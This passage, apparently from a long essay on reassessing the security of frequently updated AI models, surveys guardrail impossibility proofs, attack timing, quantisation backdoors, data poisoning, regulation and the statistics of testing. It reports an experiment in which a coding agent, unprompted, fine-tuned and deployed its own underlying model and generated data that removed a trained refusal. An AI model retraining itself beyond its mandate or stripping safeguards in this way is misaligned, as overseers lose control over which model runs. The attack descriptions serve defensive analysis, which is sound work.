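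There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any low-effort check will always work. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever take a forbidden action. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until it happens, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and take the forbidden action only if it finds one, so certifying the program as safe would prove the conjecture.

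If the rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can always get the right answer by running the program for T steps. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster, because for any much faster checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Checking the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while checking 128 steps missed none at any length. The same pattern seems likely for model updates, although they differ from programs. A quick measure may catch most accidental faults and still miss a change designed to evade it. The premise that no quick measure is reliable is therefore strongest when attackers can influence the training data.

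### How long an attacker needs

A version of Cursor's programming model may be live for only five hours, which gives an attacker little time to study it. NCSC lists this "moving target" effect as one of the benefits of continual learning.

Automated attacks can be fast enough to succeed against a version that is replaced after a few hours. *ALIBI* (2026) tested an attack that adds misleading comments to code to fool language models that look for vulnerabilities. The attack succeeded more than half the time against each of four detectors with about ten queries, and around 90% of the time with 30. *SecPO* (2026) trained a language model to resist prompt injection, and successful attacks on the hardened model took 227 queries on average. At one query a minute, such an attack would take just under four hours, leaving about an hour to use it before a five-hour version is replaced.

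Some attackers don't need to search for a weakness. Someone who has planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, and someone with an attack that worked on the previous version can try it again. A weakness can also persist after the version that introduced it is replaced, and replacing a version doesn't recover data that an attacker has stolen from it.

An operator also can't rely fully on both the moving-target defence and the argument that old evidence keeps its value. If an update changes a model enough to break existing attacks, it probably also makes some of the operator's test results out of date. If the model hardly changes, the results remain valid, but the attacks still work too.

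An update can change which weaknesses a model has while leaving their overall number about the same. When M5 replaced M3, the outcome of attacks changed on 270 images, but the total number of vulnerable images hardly fell. Some old attacks would therefore have failed, but an attacker who searched again would have found almost as many weaknesses as before. Short-lived versions protect against attacks that need long preparation on one exact model, but they give little protection against an attack that takes an hour to find or that the attacker planted in advance.

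### Vassilev's proof

Reassessing at every update would still leave a gap if attackers can get better while the model stays the same. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, gives an influential mathematical argument for this view. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev is a scientist, his proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output) can resist every adversarial prompt.

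Vassilev's 2025 preprint gives the full proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems. It assumes that attackers work only through prompts and that a policy divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. It treats guardrails as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. At first, it also assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The proof then has four steps:

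1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement, it outputs that prompt. Only the number n varies in this program, and n takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
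4. If this program ever output a prompt, then a program much shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the statement would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the steps above. The checker can't prove that a prompt has no short description, but a filter doesn't need that proof to block the prompt. The search program even has to recognise forbidden prompts to go through them.

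The theorem also has a simple counterexample, a guardrail that blocks every prompt. It is finite, and no adversarial prompt can get past it. It would make the system useless, so a correct theorem would have to require that the system also answers acceptable prompts. Vassilev includes that requirement in his definition of alignment, but the proof never uses it.

Vassilev offers a second version of the proof for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This version has a further problem, because the search program must contain the guardrails and still be shorter than n. A prompt of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters per token, takes about 32 million bits to store. A guardrail that is a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits. Unless someone could compress that network more than 500-fold, the search program would be longer than any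 prompt that fits, and the contradiction would disappear.

A follow-up by Hasan (2026), *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, states its assumptions more openly but has a similar gap. It shows that, for large enough n, no fixed proof system can prove that an output both complies with a policy and has no description shorter than n. But compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy forbids digits, for example, a program can check any text for them, however complicated the text is. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output, which the theorem does not rule out.

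Other work better supports the practical claim that filters fail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Such models can therefore exist, although a particular commercial model may not be one of them. AISI's testers have also bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried. It is reasonable to expect that attackers will eventually beat any given set of guardrails, but experience supports this better than Vassilev's proof does.

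### When attacks improve and the model does not change

Even a flawless proof that a successful attack exists would not show how much effort it takes to find the attack. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts 10% of the time, in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time, and in 10,000 attempts almost always. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly derives limits on attack success that depend on the attacker's search budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures a model's robustness as a function of the computing power an attacker uses.

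Vassilev accepts that cost is what matters in practice. He notes that his proof does not show how to construct an attack, and he told NIST that the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. The hardened model in *SecPO* makes some progress toward that goal. Hardening cut attack success rates by about a factor of ten, and the mean cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude money spent on failed attacks, which became more common, so the true cost of a success rose by more than this. But $35 is still very little to pay for access to a company's email.

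These costs can fall without any change to the model. Someone may publish a better attack, computing may become cheaper, or an attacker may discover a weakness in another company's system and try it elsewhere. An unchanged model that passed its assessment in January can therefore be insecure in June. If operators test only when they release an update, a frozen model will never be tested again.

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, argues for automatic attack tests whenever a model, its prompts or an agent's configuration changes, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The operator makes all of these changes. Vassilev's advice also covers the time between them. He recommends that testers search for new attacks continuously, and that operators keep updating their guardrails and prepare to limit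 the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sound, although his proof doesn't establish it.

### The security cost of waiting

While an operator tests an update, the old version stays in use with all its known weaknesses. If the update would make attacks ten times less likely to succeed, as hardening did in *SecPO*, a week of testing means another week at the higher success rate.

Suppose spammers have found a trick that costs a company £1,000 a day, and an update would stop it. Testing the update takes two days, so waiting costs £2,000. The update has a 5% chance of opening a new hole, which would cost £4,000 a day for the ten days it would take to notice, so the expected loss is £2,000. If the tests would catch 60% of such holes, they would save £1,200 on average. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the company would do better to release the update at once.

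The answer changes if the update only makes recommendations slightly more accurate. Waiting then leaves no known hole open, so the tests are worth finishing first if they cost less than the £1,200 they save. The answer also changes if the new hole would cost £40,000 a day, because the tests would then save £12,000. Operators often don't have the estimates these calculations need, and the cost of a medical records leak is especially hard to estimate. Still, the calculations show that requiring every test to be finished before every release can make a system less secure.

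An operator may be able to avoid the choice by making a limited change first. A narrow rule that blocks the spammers' trick could stop most of the losses within hours, while testers take two days to examine the retrained model. The rule also needs checking in case it blocks legitimate messages, but this is much quicker than assessing a new model.

### What the premises support

The premises support a weaker duty than a full security assessment of every version. When an update could have changed security-relevant behaviour, and the operator can't show that the change was confined, someone should decide how much of the old evidence still applies and test whatever it no longer covers, in proportion to the harm a failure could cause. The operator may do some of this testing after release if delaying the update would be more dangerous. A version that stays in service also needs new tests when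 attacks improve.

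## Which changes count as a new version

A duty to reassess new versions depends on what counts as a new version. An operator who checks only for changed parameters would miss several other changes that matter to an attacker.

### Hard cases

Suppose a bank's fraud detector scores each payment from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. After complaints from honest customers, the bank raises this threshold to 0.90. The model's parameters stay the same, but a stolen-card payment that scores 0.85 now goes through. Criminals can also get a payment that scores 0.95 through with less disguise, because they have to lower its score by only 0.05 instead of 0.15. The bank can check part of the effect by counting the confirmed frauds among last month's payments that scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

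Operators often compress a model by rounding its parameters so that it needs less memory, which is known as quantisation. This changes the parameters only slightly, but Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can publish a language model that behaves well until someone compresses it. The attack works because many values round to the same number. For example, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1 when rounded to whole numbers. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves when compressed, then retrains the uncompressed model to behave well while keeping each parameter within the range that rounds to the same number. Tests on the uncompressed model would not reveal the problem, so testers need to attack the compressed model that users get.

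A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before each conversation. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to curb the model's flattery. A quick edit can also remove a protection, such as a line that tells the model to ignore commands in incoming emails.

Adding a tool can make an attack far more harmful without making it more likely to succeed. Suppose hidden instructions in emails fool an assistant 2% of the time. If the assistant can only summarise emails, the victim gets a misleading summary. If it can also send emails, the same attack could forward private messages to a stranger. Repeating the attack test would still give 2%, so the assessor also has to estimate the harm again.

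Some operators train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, for each customer. Each adapter combined with the shared model is a separate version, so an operator with 10,000 customers serves 10,000 versions. A faulty adapter affects only one customer, so testing a sample of the adapters may be reasonable. But an update to the shared model changes all 10,000 versions at once, and the operator trained each adapter to work with the old model. Tests on the new shared model alone would cover none of the versions that customers use.

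Stored memory can change a product every time someone uses it. Tests with an empty memory would have missed the drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues found in their programming agent. Testers can't reassess an agent after each saved note, but they can test it with the kind of memory a long-standing user would have built up.

An operator may also update a safety filter without changing the model. Earlier tests of the model by itself remain valid, but tests of the whole product may not, because the new filter could block a recent jailbreak and let through one that the old filter caught.

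### Models that change behind the same name

Many companies rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. Each request includes the model's name, and the provider can change which version that name refers to. After such a change, the customer's earlier security test results are for a version the customer no longer uses.

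Even an announced change can cause problems. In *Agents don't work after upgrade off LLM*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Sissekitpedersen (2026) complained that several agents had started making mistakes after a model upgrade, and that some gave responses claiming they could no longer do their tasks. A single complaint doesn't show how common this is.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured such changes by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With a known jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of harmful questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered fewer of the questions in June than in March, but GPT-3.5 went from answering 2% to 8%. The test used only 100 questions, so the rise for GPT-3.5 could be partly chance. The results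 still suggest that customers can't assume a provider's updates all change security in the same direction.

A customer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same prompts at intervals. One different answer proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to allow for this:

1. Send each prompt several times to get a first set of answers, and do the same later to get a second set.
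2. Measure how much the two sets differ.
3. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the difference again. Repeat this many times.
4. If the original difference is larger than almost all the random ones, the model has probably changed.

With about ten answers per prompt, the researchers' best test typically detected a change 77% of the time. They also applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model Meta had published. Compression could explain some of the differences. The test can show that a model has changed, but the customer still needs security tests to find out whether the change matters.

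Some providers let customers request a model by a dated version name instead of a general one, which is known as version pinning. Pinning keeps old test results useful for longer, but it also leaves old weaknesses in place, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. It may not cover filters that the provider runs around the model, so customers should ask exactly what stays unchanged under the dated name.

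*Guidelines for secure AI system development* (UK NCSC, US CISA and partners, 2023) recommends automatic updates by default, as well as versioned APIs and preview access to new models. These recommendations can conflict, because automatic updates deliver fixes quickly while versioned APIs give customers time to test. A customer could reasonably combine them by pinning a version, testing its replacement during the preview, and switching by a fixed date.

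Telling users about an update would also help. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires operators to tell users before updating a model.

### Agents that retrain the model they run on

An operator may not know that it has a new version if a software agent created that version. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments with two copies of one model, both of which loaded their parameters from the same stored model. One copy ran an application that translated plain English into a query language called kelp, and the other ran a coding agent that maintained the application.

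The researchers had invented kelp, so the application initially got every test query wrong. They told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent decided that the model was at fault, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and the model that would run future copies of the agent.

Irregular then planted six made-up secrets in the fine-tuning data, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. The updated model could later reproduce three of them: an API key, an email address and a home address. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent wrote a program that generated training examples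 containing the competitors' names, so it didn't need the model to answer the forbidden questions. Training on those examples removed the refusal.

These experiments made retraining unusually attractive because the agent had the parameters, training tools and a way to deploy the result, and the model could not write the language the task required. Irregular found that agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when an obvious fix was available in the application's code, and that they did not reliably complete the whole update. The experiments show that retraining can happen during routine maintenance, but not how often it happens in real companies.

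A policy of reassessing every scheduled release would miss an update like this, because nobody scheduled it. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all and who evaluates and approves the result. The live servers could enforce approval by loading a model only if its hash is on an approved list that the agent cannot edit.

### What guidance means by "major"

NCSC and CISA accept that changes to "data, models or prompts" can alter a system's behaviour, and recommend that developers "treat major updates like new versions". The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice (2025) is more specific and advises new security testing after a major update. ETSI uses the same wording, and none of the three documents defines "major".

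All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard, but adoption alone does not oblige any company to follow it. For companies that choose to follow it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, such as the advice to retest after major updates.

Other parts of the standard are stricter about changes that an operator might consider minor. Developers and operators "shall" repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. They also "shall" consider the security risks of any new or updated setting, which would cover the bank's new threshold. ETSI recommends logging changes to system prompts.

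ETSI requires developers to ensure that all models they release have been through a security assessment. It probably did not intend this to include every nightly version, even though the literal wording does. Otherwise there would be little point in the separate recommendation to retest after major updates.

For security, it makes sense to call an update major if it could let an attacker do something new or make an existing attack easier or more harmful. The most likely mistake is to judge the update by the work that went into it. A team might remove a protection with a five-minute prompt edit, or spend months on a new model that behaves much like the old one.

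### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act is binding, but its rule on modified systems applies only to "high-risk" ones. These include AI used in hiring, policing and access to essential services, and some AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same user.

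Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The quotation is from the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

This definition can be hard to apply because a provider may need to test a system to find out whether an update has affected its compliance. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page is broader, treating a system as new if a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. A recital helps courts interpret an article but does not create duties of its own.

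For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. The main question is how precisely the provider must describe these changes. If the documentation says only that the model will be retrained every night on new data, almost any result would count as planned. The provider could instead promise that the model will always catch at least 90% of known attacks, and a version that catches 80% would then fall outside the plan. The Article refers to changes to the system "and its performance", which suggests that a retraining schedule alone is not enough.

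The provider has security duties even when the exemption applies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become its future inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A poisoned update could therefore breach Article 15 without being a substantial modification.

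Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them. The deadline for listed uses such as hiring and policing moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

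### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified updates without applying for permission each time. Non-binding FDA guidance explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. Once the FDA approves a plan, the manufacturer may skip a new application only for changes consistent with that plan.

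The process works like this:

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model to produce fewer false alarms.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and includes the scores that a new version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of several changes together.
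4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. For each later update, the manufacturer follows the protocol. It releases a version that passes and keeps a record, and it does not release one that fails.
6. If the manufacturer wants to make a change outside the plan, it must work out whether it needs a new FDA review.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described hypothetical software that monitors intensive care patients and raises an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. A version that achieves this can go into use. But the manufacturer needs a new review to claim that the software can also predict instability, because doctors would use that information differently.

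Suppose the protocol requires the software to catch at least 95% of emergencies. One retrained version cuts false alarms from 20% to 15% and catches 96% of emergencies, so the manufacturer can release it. Another cuts false alarms to 10% but fails the requirement because it catches only 93% of emergencies, even though nurses might prefer it.

The FDA's approach formalises the idea that testers can rely partly on evidence about the training process. It goes further than the EU exemption because the manufacturer must specify the tests as well as the changes. But those tests limit security risk only if they include attacks. The image classifiers that positive-congruent training made easier to attack would have passed a protocol that measured only accuracy.

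### Rules for the most powerful models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is also binding. It applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, no later than the day it deploys the model.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes their own method for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. They can set a lenient threshold, but they must publish it and follow it.

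Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter agree to justify why a model's most serious risks are acceptable. They must update that justification if they have good reason to think that something has seriously undermined it. Further training, a new tool or an incident could do this, so the code also covers cases where the parameters never change. For the most capable models, signatories must update their reports at least every six months.

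AI companies' frameworks have used several kinds of trigger for re-evaluating models. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with improvements in how well the training uses it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set its triggers at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, and updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, without setting thresholds for computing power or time.

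These triggers were mainly meant to catch dangerous new abilities, such as skill at hacking, but a model can become easier to attack without gaining any of them. The time limits are also very long compared with the fastest release cycles. A model retrained every five hours would go through about 876 versions in six months.

### One fraud detector under three rules

If a bank retrained its fraud detector every night, the ETSI standard, the EU AI Act and the FDA's procedure would treat the changes differently. The table shows a hypothetical case in which all three apply. In practice, the bank can choose to follow ETSI, but the FDA regulates medical devices, and the AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its list of high-risk credit-scoring systems.

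| Change | ETSI | EU AI Act, if high-risk | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nightly retraining | Repeat the data checks. Retest security only if the update is "major". | No new assessment if the bank planned the change and its effect on performance. | Release if the new version passes the agreed tests. |
| Retraining on data that an attacker has poisoned | The same, unless the data checks find the poison. | Unclear, because the bank planned the retraining but not the result. | Release unless the agreed tests find the problem. |
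| Raising the blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | Consider the security risks of the new setting. | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance. | Outside the plan, unless the bank listed it. |
| Using the scores to decide who gets a loan | Probably "major", so retest. | New assessment, because the purpose has changed. | Outside the plan, so a new review is likely. |

The rules differ most on ordinary retraining. ETSI requires some work every night but lets the bank decide when to repeat the security tests. The AI Act could allow years of nightly updates under one good plan. Only the FDA's approach would require each version to pass tests agreed with a regulator, and for a model retrained nightly, those tests would have to finish before morning.

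Poisoning is the hardest case for all of these rules. If an attacker poisons the data for a bank's nightly update of its fraud detector, the update still uses the same code and the usual amount of data. A rule based on the type of change would treat it as routine, although the attacker may have taught the detector to ignore a particular kind of fraud. Only a check on the data or on the new version's behaviour could reveal the poisoning.

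The loan decision would also change the bank's legal position. The AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank would lose the fraud exception for that use even if it had not changed any parameters.

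## Why testing cannot easily keep pace with frequent releases

Testers have until morning to check a nightly release, but Cursor's release cycle can be as short as five hours. At that pace, an operator releases 4.8 versions a day, or 1,752 a year, and even routine tests become expensive.

### Results that arrive too late

Suppose testers begin a 24-hour assessment when a version goes live. By the time they finish, that version has been out of service for 19 hours and four newer versions have been released. The result comes too late to stop the release of the tested version, but the operator can still use it to check whether a weakness has survived into the current version and to warn anyone the weakness exposed.

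Hiring more testers would not remove the delay. Five teams working in parallel could assess every version and produce a result every five hours, but each assessment would still take a day.

The operator could instead hold each version back until its assessment ends, so that users still get a new version every five hours, but a day late. This would suit some products, but not one like Cursor's, which learns from users' reactions to its latest version. With a one-day hold, the model in training would be about five versions ahead of the one users were reacting to. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older versions' data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

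Cursor's five-hour cycle also has to include collecting the data, training the model and deploying it, so even a one-hour test would take up a fifth of the cycle.

### How many attempts one version needs

Suppose testers make n independent attacks on a version and all of them fail. If the true attack success rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a rate of p or higher at 95% confidence once this probability falls to 5%. For p = 0.1%,

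n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If about 3,000 attacks all fail, testers can conclude that the attack success rate is below 0.1%. Even then, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts could succeed.

Testers often want to know whether an update has made a model easier to attack. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts on each version. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300.

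| What the testers want to know | Attempts per version | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Is the success rate below 0.1%? | 3,000 | 5.3 million |
| Has it risen from 1% to 2%? | 2,300 | 4.0 million |
| Has it risen from 0.1% to 0.2%? | 23,500 | 41 million |

A computer can easily make 3,000 attempts in an hour if each is a single question that the model answers in seconds. But if each attempt is a ten-minute task for an agent, 3,000 attempts take 500 hours of running time, so testers would need to run 500 copies of the agent in parallel to finish in an hour.

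The cost also depends on what counts as an attempt. The SecPO averages for the hardened model work out to about 15 cents a query, so 2,300 single queries would cost about $350 per version, or $620,000 a year. If each attempt were instead a full search by an automated attacker, at about $35 each, testing would cost about $80,000 per version, or $141 million a year.

### Why attack tests are not random samples

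The formulas treat each attempt as an independent trial. Attempts in attack tests are rarely independent, because testers usually apply each technique to many different requests. Suppose 3,000 attempts consist of 30 techniques, each applied to 100 requests. If a technique that fails on one request also fails on all the others, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials. Zero successes in 30 trials shows only that the success rate is below 9.5%. In practice, the outcomes for each technique will agree to some extent, so the correct upper limit lies between 0.1%, the limit for 3,000 independent trials, and 9.5%.

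An attacker who adapts to the model looks for attacks that work rather than choosing them at random. If one technique in 1,000 defeats a model every time, random testing will show a success rate of about 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that technique will always succeed. Fixed attack sets also overstate robustness because real attackers can design new attacks for the specific model.

### False alarms over a year

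If testers compare each version with the one before at the 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm whenever security has not changed. If none of the 1,752 releases in a year changed security, testers would get about 88 false alarms, or one every four days. In about half of them, the new version would look more secure than the old one, so an operator who investigated only apparent losses would still have about 44 to deal with.

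If one update in 100 really raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, there would be about 18 bad updates a year, and the tests would catch 14 of them. The tests would also raise about 43 false alarms over apparent losses, so three out of four investigations would find nothing wrong.

The standard way to prevent this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The operator would then have at least a 95% chance of a year without a false alarm. But with 2,300 attempts per version, the stricter test would detect a rise from 1% to 2% only about 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 7,500 attempts per version.

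### How a test set wears out

New test cases take time to write and label, so operators reuse old ones. But a developer who keeps changing a model in response to its test results will gradually fit the model to those cases. Its score then rises faster than its real performance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a test set can inflate a classifier's score, even when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two equally likely labels chosen at random. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label by chance in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was too high because the analyst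 had already used the same test set to help choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between the analyst and the test set. If a classifier's scores on the training and test sets are close, the software returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. This prevented overfitting in the experiment, but the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to four percentage points. An error of that size would hide a rise in attack success from 1% to 2%.

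Machine learning competitions have the same problem when entrants can submit many times and see a score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant who knows nothing about the task can exploit this. The entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and enters their majority vote on each case. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,752 submissions, one for each release in a year, the final entry would score about 65% on those labels but would do no better than guessing on any other data.

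Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so leaderboard entrants can't learn from small chance differences. This works well for a leaderboard but less well for a release gate, because an operator needs to know if the newest version is worse than the last, and the Ladder would just repeat the previous best score.

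Overfitting may build up much more slowly when nobody is trying to cheat. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on photo quality and found that ordinary scoring had caused little overfitting. However, the submissions came from 200 teams, or about nine each, so most teams had little chance to learn from their scores. A single training system that makes a new version every five hours produces 1,752 in a row each year, so it has far more chance to learn from its scores.

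### How large a reusable test set must be

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that calculates how many test cases a series of releases needs. It also warns the operator when a test set has had too much use. The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one. For one version and n independent test cases,

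Pr[|measured rate − true rate| > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

With H versions, the probability that at least one measurement is wrong by more than ε is at most H times as large. To keep this probability below δ, the operator needs

n ≥ ln(2H/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

Suppose the operator wants every measurement in a year to be within one percentage point, with 95% confidence overall. Then ε is 0.01, H is 1,752 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 70,080 is 11.16, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives about 56,000. The operator therefore needs about 56,000 cases, which can be used for the whole year.

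This assumes that the operator would have produced the same versions whatever the test results were. If each pass or fail may shape the next version, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, making 2^H − 1 possible versions in total. The operator will build only 1,752 of them but can't know in advance which ones, so the test set has to be large enough for all of them. Replacing H with 2^H gives

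n ≥ [(H + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] ÷ (2ε²).

For 1,752 releases, the number of test cases needed is 1,218.1 ÷ 0.0002, or about 6.1 million. This is 109 times as many as before, but fewer than the roughly 98 million needed if every version had a new test set.

A five-hour cycle formally needs the larger number, 6.1 million cases. If a version fails, the operator will probably discard it and train the next one from the last version that passed, so every result affects what comes next. But the larger number protects against the worst possible use of those results. An operator who isn't trying to beat the test can probably manage with far fewer cases, although the photo competition is only weak evidence of this.

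Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious because it allows for any success rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. When the variation is known to be small, Renggli and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which gives a tighter bound. If attack success rates never exceeded 2%, Bennett's inequality would reduce the 56,000 cases to about 5,200 and the 6.1 million to about 560,000. These smaller tests would measure a version with a much higher rate less precisely, but that version would fail anyway.

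Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels reasonable for 32 evaluations, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. They assume one evaluation a day, so the labels last about a month. If the model were evaluated every five hours, they would last less than a week.

When successive versions behave similarly, Renggli and colleagues save work by labelling only the cases on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence. At five seconds per label, this takes one person about three hours, which is manageable for a daily release but would use more than half of a five-hour cycle.

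One testing system was tried on eight successive models from a competition to identify emotions in text. Measuring improvements to within two points would have required 44,268 labelled cases under Hoeffding's inequality. The system needed no more than the 5,509 available because successive models disagreed on at most 10% of cases.

This method saves less work in security testing, because testers have to attack both versions to find where the results differ, and running the attacks may take more work than judging the results. Renggli and colleagues' system also can't detect drift, so a test set can become outdated before it has been used too many times.

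### Small losses that add up

If a release gate allowed no measured loss, it would by chance reject about half the versions that were exactly as good as the last. Operators therefore usually allow a small margin. But if each version may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, 100 updates can lose 10 points even though every version passes its test. With an update every five hours, this takes about 21 days. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by poisoning a model slowly.

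A smaller margin would not help much, because testers can't reliably measure such small changes. Distinguishing attack success rates of 10% and 10.1% takes about 1.4 million attempts per version.

In some drug trials, researchers have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, treatments can become less effective with each approval. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) found that the same thing can happen when a manufacturer updates medical software under a plan agreed with the FDA.

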